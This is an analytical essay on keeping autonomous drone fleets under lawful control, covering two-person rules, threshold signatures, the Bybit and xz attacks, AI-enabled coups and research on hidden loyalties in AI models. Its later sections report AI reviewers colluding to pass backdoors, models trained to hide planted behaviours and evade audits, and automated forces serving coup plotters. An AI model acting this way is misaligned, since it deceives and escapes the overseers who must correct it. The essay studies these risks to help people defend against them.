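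A robotaxi company can usually program its vehicles to stop when they lose contact, and concentrate on making them stop somewhere safe. Armed forces, however, have opponents who cut links on purpose. If military drones abandon their missions when they lose contact, an opponent can stop a whole fleet by jamming its links, without stealing any cryptographic keys. If the drones continue, they may attack after a ceasefire, or after their commander has learned that the target is a school or that friendly troops have moved in.

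Armed forces have chosen to call off attacks when contact is lost if a mistaken attack would be worse than a failed one. In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure called "fail safe". Bombers sent towards the Soviet Union turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on, so a loss of communications could have prevented an attack but not started one.

The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it loses control of it. This limit protects ships that pass later, but it suits a drifting mine better than a drone that needs three hours to reach its target.

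The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets after losing contact. They could still attack targets an authorised operator had already chosen, so the rule does not help a commander who wants to call off the original attack.

The time between the last possible human decision and the strike matters more than whether the weapon is out of contact when it hits. Supporters of letting the weapon continue can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The comparison is fair for a drone in the last seconds of its approach, when there is little time for anyone to change their mind. It is much weaker for a flight of several hours, during which the target may move or the war may end.

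In Ukraine, drones that depend on a radio link often fail because of jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Often the pilot picks the target and software steers the drone through the final stretch, where jamming tends to be strongest. Given the higher success rate, few commanders under fire would choose a drone that turns back when it loses contact.

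A drone on a fibre-optic cable stays under its pilot's control despite the jamming, so the pilot can still break off an attack at the last moment. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. A drone with onboard autonomy has no such limit, but if it can finish its mission without a link, it may also be impossible to recall. On long flights, a commander can keep some control by adding a satellite link or setting a time after which the drone must abandon the attack. An enemy may be able to jam the satellite link too, and the time limit has to be long enough for the drone to reach its target.

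## Can a two-person rule be enforced in software?

The American bombers turned back unless they received a coded order. This was safe only if no single officer could send that order. Nuclear forces guard against one person acting alone with a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. In a missile bunker, the rule depends on safes and metal keys. A fleet owner who wants the same protection for a software update or a change of cryptographic keys needs a substitute for these.

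### Two officers and a sealed code

A Minuteman missile crew has two officers. When a launch order arrives, they open a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Both officers compare the sealed code inside with the code in the order and must agree that they match. They then turn their launch keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes a voting system among the five crews that control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes by turning its keys, and two votes launch the missiles. An officer who wanted to start a war would therefore need a partner and another crew of two. A real order is also hard to block, because the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused.

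American rules for handling secret key material require a container with two combination locks. Nobody may know both combinations, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the contents. The US Air Force also requires each person in a two-person team to know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly. Software can easily count two approvals, but it can't easily verify that both people understood what they approved.

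### Locks inside the weapon

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a host country's army might otherwise have seized a weapon and used it. Some early locks took five numbers, so that one person could know the first three and another the last three. Many officers disliked the locks because a fault might disable a weapon in a crisis.

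Today, the launch message carries the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads, according to Knight-Boyle. A crew that wanted to launch without an order would not have those codes.

Such a lock protects nothing if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeroes, and that crews had to confirm this as part of their checklists until 1977. The Air Force has disputed this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeroes to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the missiles had the same weakness as the Polish wind farms that used default passwords.

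Who controls the codes can matter more than who has the weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory but could not use them without codes that Russia controlled. Pakistani officials later worried that locks from the United States might contain a hidden off switch. Fleet owners have a similar worry about their suppliers.

### No veto over the president

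The crew's comparison tests whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker know almost nothing about why an order was given, so they can't judge whether it is lawful either.

The two-person rule does not apply to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The president has to prove his identity with a code, but according to the Congressional Research Service, he does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule him. Senior officers must refuse an unlawful order, but no technical lock enforces that duty, so it depends on their judgement and courage. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that past reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike.

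A fleet owner has to decide how far up the organization the rule applies. If an agency requires two employees to approve each change to its fleet's keys, a dishonest employee can't change the keys alone. The agency's director still can, by ordering two employees to approve the change, unless the director's decisions also need someone else's consent.

### Two approvals for one order

The simplest software version is dual approval, in which one person drafts an order and the system holds it until another approves it. Amazon's cloud service offers this for sensitive operations. Each request opens a session with a time limit, and a set number of named people must approve before the operation goes ahead.

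In the hypothetical fleet, either the agency's server or the vehicles could check the approvals. A check on the server is easier to set up, but an intruder who takes over the server can skip it. If each vehicle requires two valid signatures from different keys, the intruder has to obtain both keys. Both signatures must cover the complete order, including the list of vehicles and the expiry time. Otherwise, somebody could get approval to change the keys of one vehicle and reuse that approval for all 1,024.

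### Dividing a job between people

Separation of duties gives different steps of a job to different people. At the agency, for instance, the employee who registers approvers' keys should not be allowed to approve orders. An employee who could do both might register a second key under an invented name and then approve each order twice.

Software can require approvals from two accounts, but it can't verify that two different people control them. Someone at the agency therefore has to meet each new approver in person. Adding an approver should require at least as many approvals as the most sensitive action that person could later authorise.

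### Reading code before release

In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into a release. The system that stores the code can refuse unapproved changes and cancel an approval if the author edits the code afterwards, but it can't make the reviewer read carefully. A reviewer is also more likely to find an honest mistake than a flaw that a skilled colleague has disguised as one.

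The second person's code review protects the fleet only if the manufacturer builds its release from the code that person read. Reproducible builds let an outsider confirm this. For an onboard decision model, the second person has to rely on tests.

### Splitting one signing key

A threshold signature needs several key holders to make it but looks like the work of one. It builds on a method for sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 31 and any two of three people should be able to use it. Draw a straight line that starts at a height of 31 and rises by 12 with each step. The three people receive the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 43, 55 and 67. Two points determine a line, so the people with 43 and 67 can work back to the start:

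1.5 × 43 − 0.5 × 67 = 31

A person with only one share, which is a single point, can draw lines through it from any starting height. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so one share gives no hint of the secret.

If the holders had to put the secret back together each time they used it, the computer that did so could keep a copy. A method called FROST avoids this. The Internet Research Task Force published it in June 2024 as an informational document. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, divide the signing into two rounds. In the first, each holder generates random numbers for one-time use and sends a coordinator values computed from them. In the second, the coordinator sends out the message and all of those values, and each holder returns a piece of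 the signature:

piece = random part + weight × key share × c

The number c depends on the message, the group's public key and the values from the first round. In the example, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. If c is 10, the two holders contribute 645 and −335, each plus a random part. The coordinator adds these and gets 310, which is the key (31) times c, plus the two random parts. A single signer with the whole key would have produced a signature of the same form, but here nobody has put the key together. The random parts hide the shares, and each holder must delete theirs after use because using one twice could let an attacker work out the key.

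One version of FROST produces signatures that pass the ordinary Ed25519 check. If the invented fleet's vehicles already perform that check, the agency can introduce a threshold rule without changing their software. But the signature doesn't show which two holders made it, so the agency also needs a tamper-evident log of who took part.

Connolly and colleagues describe several limits of FROST. It is secure only while attackers control fewer holders than the threshold, and a large quantum computer could break it. One holder can stall a signature by refusing to take part or sending a bad signature piece, though the coordinator can identify who sent the bad piece and start again without that person. They also leave open how the holders get their key shares. If a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, the dealer has the whole key until it is deleted, so the two-person rule initially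 depends on one person or machine. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly.

The mathematics doesn't give the holders a reason to sign a message. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check what they sign to avoid becoming "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". If two of the agency's three holders set their computers to sign whatever arrives, anyone who can send requests to both computers can use the key to sign any message.

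### Which fleet actions can wait for two people?

| Action | Suitable check | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Changing order keys or the list of approvers | Threshold signature, with different staff registering approvers | Hours or days |
| Releasing a software update | Code review at the manufacturer, then a threshold signature from the agency | Usually days |
| Transferring command to another control station | Dual approval, normally one from each station | Minutes |
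| Arming a payload | Dual approval with a short expiry time | Seconds or minutes |
| Stopping one vehicle in an emergency | One person | Seconds |
| Avoiding a collision | The vehicle alone | Less than a second |

A vehicle flying at 15 metres a second travels 1.8 kilometres during a two-minute approval, so steering and other actions that must happen immediately can't wait for a second person. If the station handing over a vehicle has failed or been captured, a third station could approve the transfer in its place.

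Stopping a vehicle should usually need fewer people than arming it. But after the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, an owner might reasonably want two people to approve an order that stops the whole fleet at once. The owner could also let one person suspend a key that looks stolen but require two to restore it.

### Two out of three

Suppose the agency has three key holders and any two can approve an action. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker controls that person's approval, and these chances are independent. An attacker needs two holders or all three:

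3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

The chance of misuse is therefore about 0.03 per cent. If each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, again independently, the chance that at least two can be reached is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

The table compares this with other rules under the same assumptions.

| Approvals needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that approval is possible |
|---|---|---|
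| 1 of 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 99.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three holders is both safer and more available than relying on a single holder, but this result depends heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose all three use the same approval software, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that an attacker has altered it to deceive them all. The chance of misuse rises to about 0.53 per cent, nearly 18 times the figure for independent holders. Moving to three of five would reduce it only to about 0.5 per cent, because the same software would deceive the extra holders too.

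### Bybit's signers and their shared screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a North Korean hacking operation. Bybit kept the money in a "cold wallet", a store meant for long-term holdings, and several employees had to sign each transfer out of it.

Bybit's staff signed transfers through a website run by another company, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the attackers tricked one of Safe's developers and took over his workstation, which gave them access to Safe's cloud account. There they altered the code that the website sent to its users. When Bybit's staff began a routine transfer, the website showed the transaction they expected. According to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the one they signed gave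 the attackers control of the wallet.

The signatures were genuine and there were enough of them, so a threshold signature would not have prevented the theft. Investigators from the security company Sygnia found the altered code on every machine that staff had used to start or sign the transaction, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports. The code took effect only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers and may have been for testing. The attackers restored the normal code two minutes after the theft.

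Bybit (2025) stressed that investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems, and no one has shown otherwise. This corrects an early view from the security company Trail of Bits, whose *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Bybit still had a chance to notice the attack, because signers approved the transaction on small hardware devices whose screens the altered website did not control. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, admitted that he had not fully checked the transaction on his device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

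A closer look probably would not have helped him much. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) names the attack on the supplier and the failure to verify on a separate device as immediate causes, but it also shows that the false transaction differed from a normal one in a few technical fields. The second screen was independent, but most people could not have interpreted the fields it displayed.

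#### Making a second screen useful

Trail of Bits recommends EIP-7730, a format that lets a hardware device show a transaction's details, such as the amount and the recipient, in plain words. In the invented fleet, an approver's device could independently decode an order and display "Replace the order keys on 1,024 vehicles". An approver who expected to change the keys on 16 would know something was wrong.

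Staff at Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, review the shared registry of files that supplies the translations. The translations are much better than a string of digits, but a false or careless entry could mislead every device that used it. The agency could reduce this danger by having two teams write the display software separately, and by telling approvers about planned changes through a channel other than the approval request.

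The Wilson Center suggests simulating a transaction before anyone signs it, checking the raw data outside the website, and delaying large withdrawals. A delay would also suit key changes in a fleet. If every change took effect only after a day, any of the three holders could examine it on another computer and object. But one malicious holder could object to every change, so the agency would need a way to remove that person.

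### The xz backdoor

The attackers at Bybit deceived honest approvers, whereas someone spent more than two years becoming an approver for xz, a free data compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts with little history complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Tan gradually gained the authority to publish releases.

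In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases with a hidden backdoor that could have let whoever held a certain private key run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and announced it on 29 March. By then, mostly test versions of Linux had included the releases. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

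XZ Utils, the compression software backdoored in 2024, had two maintainers but didn't require both to approve a release. It's uncertain whether such a two-person rule would have helped. Part of the backdoor was disguised as test data, and the part that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code. Lasse Collin, the maintainer who hadn't planted it, could have read all of the source and missed the backdoor. He would have needed to compare the package with the source, and he had good reason to trust a colleague who had done years of sound work.

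The 1 per cent figure in the calculation doesn't apply to an attacker like this. If one of the agency's three holders is already working for the attacker, only one of the other two has to fail, and the chance of misuse rises from 0.03 per cent to about 2 per cent. Many observers also suspect that Tan or Tan's associates ran the accounts that pressed Collin, in which case one party was posing as several users who agreed.

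### Delay, habit and collusion

Two-person rules can work quickly, despite the usual complaint that they are slow. In nuclear practice, according to Knight-Boyle, a command centre could send out a launch order within about a minute, and missiles could leave as little as two minutes after the crews receive it. But the crews are always on duty, and they compare codes without weighing the decision. A fleet owner can also keep two approvers on duty day and night, which takes about ten people working 35 hours a week each. Approvers who also have to judge whether an action makes sense need more time than a missile crew.

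It is harder to stop people from approving requests out of habit. Trail of Bits says that rigorously checking one transaction on several devices takes several minutes, and that few people, if any, do so routinely. Suppose each of the 1,024 vehicles received ten orders a day and the second approver spent three minutes on each. That would take 512 hours a day, or 64 people working eight-hour shifts. In practice, a much smaller staff would click "approve" without looking. For the few key changes and updates in an ordinary month, three minutes each is manageable. Trail of Bits also recommends simulated attacks that test staff as well as systems. The agency could use these to give approvers practice and measure how often they reject a false request.

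After a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft in March 2015, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a member of the cabin crew went in whenever a pilot left. By 2017 the German airlines had dropped this two-person rule, arguing that it did not make flying safer and brought risks of its own. A flight attendant could open the door for the captain but might not recognise a dangerous change to the controls, which the US Air Force requires the second person to be able to do.

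The rule fails if enough holders collude. Screening staff makes this less likely, and so does choosing holders who work for separate organisations and don't share a boss. For example, in 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its air defence missiles on the condition that both governments authorise any use.

The agency could likewise give one share of its key to the manufacturer and one to another public body. But under a two-of-three rule, those two could then command the fleet without the agency. A better rule would require signatures from the agency and at least one of the other two. With the same assumptions as before, the chance of misuse would be 0.01 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.02 per cent. Approval would be possible only 89 per cent of the time, because no command could be approved while the agency's holder was unreachable. The agency could fix that by splitting its share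 among several of its staff.

### Can an AI system be the second approver?

Organisations have been reluctant to count an AI reviewer as a person. It might seem to solve the problems of delay and habit, because it can answer in seconds and doesn't become less attentive by the thousandth request. In 2025, the AI reviewer on GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, could comment on a change, but its reviews did not count towards the approvals a project required, according to GitHub's documentation. An American defence law of December 2024 sets out a policy that AI should not compromise the checking of messages from nuclear commanders, or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

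AI reviewers may not be independent either. If an AI model drafts an order and a copy of that model approves it, both may make the same mistake, or they might even collude. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this danger in 2023 by having one model check another's code for deliberate backdoors. When the checker was a copy of the model that wrote the code, they had to allow for the two recognising a secret signal and letting a backdoor through. A weaker model that they trusted not to conspire avoided this problem but was worse at spotting subtle flaws. An attacker might also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the material it reads.

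These objections are much weaker if the AI can refuse a change but not approve one. In the invented fleet, software already divides tasks among the vehicles, so if an AI counted as one of the two approvers, a single person might be left checking the work of machines. The agency could instead require two people to approve a key change and let an AI from a different supplier block it until they had looked again. If the AI missed an attack, the agency would be no worse off than with two people alone, provided they didn't check less carefully because they expected the AI to catch their mistakes.

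## Can a fleet obey valid orders and still serve the wrong people?

Every cryptographic check in a fleet verifies that an order comes from the holder of the recorded key, but none verifies that this person is entitled to give it. Even two careful people can sign a valid order that neither has the right to give. If the agency's director loses her post at nine in the morning and sends all 1,024 vehicles into the air at ten, her signature is still valid. It stays valid until somebody removes her key, and whether the fleet then obeys the right people depends on that person being right about who is in charge.

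### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He could not find this out by comparing the order with the sealed code.

The Air Force pulled Hering from training and moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, it argued that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost, and left the Air Force in 1975.

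Accounts differ on whether Hering would have turned his key. General Russell Dougherty said Hering always made that depend on his own judgement of the order. Hering said he would have obeyed, but wanted to know that somebody above him could stop an unlawful launch. The Air Force reasonably worried that a deterrent is less credible if every officer investigates the order before acting. But having officers act without investigating only works if someone else has already checked the order. An autonomous vehicle compares the codes and acts, as the Air Force wanted Hering to do.

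### Two governments with working keys

Suppose that after a disputed election two people claim to head the agency. One holds two of the control stations, the other holds the third, and all three stations have valid keys. The vehicles will follow whichever order arrived last. If one station can revoke another's key, the side that does so first gains control of the whole fleet, whatever a court decides later. Requiring approval from two stations would favour the side that holds two, even if the other claimant is the lawful head.

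Banks can face the same problem. In 2020, two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank, one appointed by Nicolás Maduro and the other by Juan Guaidó, both claimed the country's gold at the Bank of England. The Bank left the question to the English courts, which were still hearing the case two years later. The gold could stay in the vault in the meantime, but a dispute over who controls drones in flight would need a much faster answer.

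In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson, a researcher, says that a country that automates its army also builds in how the army will respond to disputes over whom it should obey, whether or not anyone has thought about it. He imagines California illegally declaring independence while much of the country sympathizes. Human soldiers would decide for themselves at the time, but automated forces would act on whatever their designers had specified years before, or on whatever their training happened to produce. Designers could make vehicles stop when they receive contradictory orders signed with valid keys, but that helps whichever side has other forces.

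### Soldiers can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that automation could remove one of the oldest checks on power. Their argument has five premises:

1. Rulers have always needed other people, and those people can refuse.
2. AI and robots will become good enough to replace them, soldiers included.
3. Armed forces will deploy such machines widely, for fear of falling behind their rivals.
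4. One person or a small group could gain control of enough of the machines.
5. The rest of the armed forces would not stop them in time.

They conclude that a very small group, perhaps one person, could seize power even in an established democracy.

History supports the claim that rulers depend on others. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, and officials have resigned instead of carrying out orders they thought wrong. But large armies have also stood by while a small part of them took over. Davidson and colleagues cite successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. Soldiers generally want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of an automated force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional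 crisis. In the invented fleet, 10 per cent is about 102 vehicles.

He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He explained it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which gives 16 per cent, then wondered whether the answer should be higher because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but little more.

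### How fast will armed forces automate?

The premises about replacing soldiers are the most open to doubt. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can do everything a soldier does, and acknowledge that the systems of April 2025 fell far short. AI has advanced quickly since then, but small strike drones in Ukraine still need crews of three to six people, according to CSIS.

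Militaries are also adopting AI unevenly. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* distinguishes official programmes, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, from experiments during exercises, updates made in a war zone and unofficial "shadow" use. This unevenness makes a sudden handover from soldiers to machines less likely, but it is only partly reassuring. Units that adopt AI unofficially may skip the vetting an official programme would get, and a coup may need only a small part of the force.

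Lindsay (2023) gives a different reason for scepticism. Conflicts fought by infiltrating institutions tend to be "protracted and ambiguous" rather than quickly won. That description fits an elected leader who gradually removes the checks on his power, which Davidson and colleagues also consider a danger. It applies less to a coup by open force, in which robots surround the parliament and the plotters don't need to win over the institutions first.

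### Open loyalty to a leader

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to gain control of the machines. The simplest is for a head of state to insist openly that the machines obey him. He may have a good legal case, because in many countries the head of state formally commands the armed forces. In one of their scenarios, a government under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. Some of the robots then obey him even when his orders are illegal.

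They propose two ways of dividing command. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, or large groups could act only when several people approve. If 16 officers each commanded 64 vehicles of the hypothetical fleet, no officer could gather 102 without another's help. But the division would offer little protection if one office could still send new software to all 1,024.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising. This would keep the human check where it matters most in a coup, but it would require weapons to tell citizens from foreign invaders, which can be very difficult in a civil war.

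A leader planning a coup could try to abolish all of these rules. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that the leader would need another party's consent to change some protections, such as the terms of a supplier's contract. They also think many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems plausible for an opportunist, but much less so for a leader who is already removing other checks.

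### Machines that follow the law

Designers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders instead of relying on commanders to give lawful ones. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot escape the law by delegating.

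*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that an AI agent should treat the law itself as a reason to act, because the threat of punishment may not work. A company might not want to build in penalties that cost it business, and an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that threats don't deter it. People may also be unable to disable an agent that is more capable than they are.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may not cover harm that arises only when machines act at great speed or in huge numbers. Legal concepts such as intent also do not fit machines well. The law can be unclear even on basic questions. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, said he was only 90 per cent sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. He added that the United States began with an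 illegal act. Davidson agreed that perfect obedience to today's law might lock in too much.

Someone also has to decide what the machines do when the law is unclear. Davidson and colleagues find a danger in every option they consider. If the machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that author gains enormous power. If they defer to a court or committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they rely on their own reading, a plotter could find a loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing the machines on as many strange cases as possible before deployment. In the interview, Davidson also suggested having an AI predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith.

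#### A new actor that nobody controls

A commander does not fully control a machine that can refuse orders. At ten orders per vehicle per day, the hypothetical fleet receives 10,240 orders a day. If the vehicles wrongly refused one in a thousand, the operator would have about ten unexplained refusals a day. These errors would also be more concentrated than those of human soldiers, because all the vehicles run the same decision model. An order that one vehicle misinterprets might stop all 1,024.

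If a fleet is designed to refuse unlawful orders, an enemy could plant false evidence that a lawful order is unlawful. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems will usually know less about a situation than a person would and be easier to fool. A plotter could use the same weakness to make an unlawful order look lawful.

Designers could limit the danger by letting a vehicle refuse an order but not resist its commander. A drone that refused would land and wait. Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that works whatever the learned model does. But if 90 per cent of the fleet lands and waits, plotters who control the other 10 per cent face no opposition. Letting the loyal vehicles fight back would solve that problem, but it would also let machines decide which government to defend.

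### Exclusive access to the best AI

A small group with far better AI than everyone else might not need the fleet's loyalty. Davidson and colleagues worry that company executives or senior officials could use such AI to break into military machines, plan a takeover or develop weapons in secret. A good command structure would not stop someone who bypassed it through a software flaw. Because the vehicles in the invented fleet are identical, one flaw could let an attacker take control of them all.

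It is uncertain whether access will become so concentrated. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs and faster AI-driven research to leave fewer companies at the frontier. But some of their evidence points the other way. More than 20 groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before.

Their main remedy is to let several independent groups use the most powerful systems, or at least monitor how others use them. They would give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and have more than one part of government oversee weapons research. They wouldn't share military capabilities widely, because each additional user might leak or misuse a dangerous tool.

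They also advise against merging all advanced AI work into a single national project unless this is needed to reduce other risks. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed national project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when few rules constrained AI companies. He thought several regulated companies would be safer still.

### Hidden loyalty and matching hashes

Anyone who reads the rules can see an open loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with open loyalties, while hidden ones need technical defences. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without its operators, users or auditors being told. Researchers in this field call that actor the principal, but "beneficiary"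 is clearer here because a fleet's actual principal would be among those deceived.

No deployed system is publicly known to have a hidden loyalty of this kind. The closest public example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, the model was looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended, so it does not meet the definition, but a deliberate loyalty might look much the same from outside.

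A matching hash shows only that a vehicle has the approved file, so it would not expose a loyalty hidden in that file. Davidson and colleagues recommend recording a model's hash immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places, so that people can detect later tampering. But if someone planted the loyalty during training, the recorded hash comes from a model that already has it.

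People also cannot look for the loyalty by reading the model as they would source code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that corrupted training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger, from a more sophisticated loyalty, which leads the model to look for opportunities to help its beneficiary. Simple backdoors are already feasible and could do serious damage to a fleet. In their hypothetical example, a weapon refuses to engage any target displaying a certain visual marker. They think current models lack the awareness and independence for the more sophisticated kind, but may gain them soon.

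### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers study this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and testing whether others can find it. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that planted behaviours could survive safety training, and that some of this training taught the model to hide them better (recounted in Lamerton and Roger, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026).

In 2025 Marks and colleagues asked four human teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). Davidson and colleagues add that the team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its training data. A fleet owner who buys a finished model usually has the same limited access as the team that failed.

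#### AuditBench

Human investigators are expensive, and a team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

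The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less. One tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models reported faults they did not have, which gave the investigator false leads. Success averaged only 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models to audit.

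These figures may be too high or too low for real audits. Ten guesses is generous, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the test does not measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted this way may be easier to find than ones that develop less directly. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might do better.

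In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported that a new method worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. This screening made the test cleaner but probably easier, since it might have excluded models with subtle loyalties. Seven successes out of seven are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 65 per cent.

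#### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger studied a case closer to the danger that worries Davidson and colleagues, giving language models of three sizes a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged harmful action when a user already held extreme views that would help this politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians.

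Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing, even when they knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. When they instead knew the politician's name but not the trigger, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers from the three main models. After manual checking, unaltered models produced no false alarms in this part of the study.

This suggests trying many names. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, counting both people and organisations, or between 500 and 2,000 if every insider who could tamper with training is included. Asking 30 questions about each of the 25 would produce only 750 answers to check. If a tenth of the answers about the right name revealed the loyalty, and the answers were independent, the chance of detecting it would be about 96 per cent. But when Lamerton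 and Roger mixed more harmless data into the training, the share of revealing answers fell to 3 per cent or less, and to zero for one model.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out corrupted examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though it became less accurate as the share fell. A fleet owner could ask for an independent audit of the data before buying a model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that this may not be enough, because some harmful traits can be passed on through examples that look harmless, and an attacker inside the company might corrupt the monitor too.

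All these experiments used language models. A small program that recognises objects for a drone has no conversation to audit, so its owner would have to test it with images, sensor data and flights.

### Using models from different suppliers

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful. It argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that nobody intended. Defenders can practise by planting loyalties themselves and studying the traces. They can also monitor what people ask a company's AI researchers to do, since an attacker would probably have to give them instructions. A company that catches an attacker can remove that person and retrain the model, whereas an unintended fault may return in the next version.

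It also predicts that different companies' models would rarely share the same hidden loyalty, because one attacker would have to infiltrate every company. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. If each model independently had a 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty to the same person, the chance that both did would be 0.25 per cent. The real chance could be much higher if both companies trained on the same corrupted data or used the same AI to help build their models.

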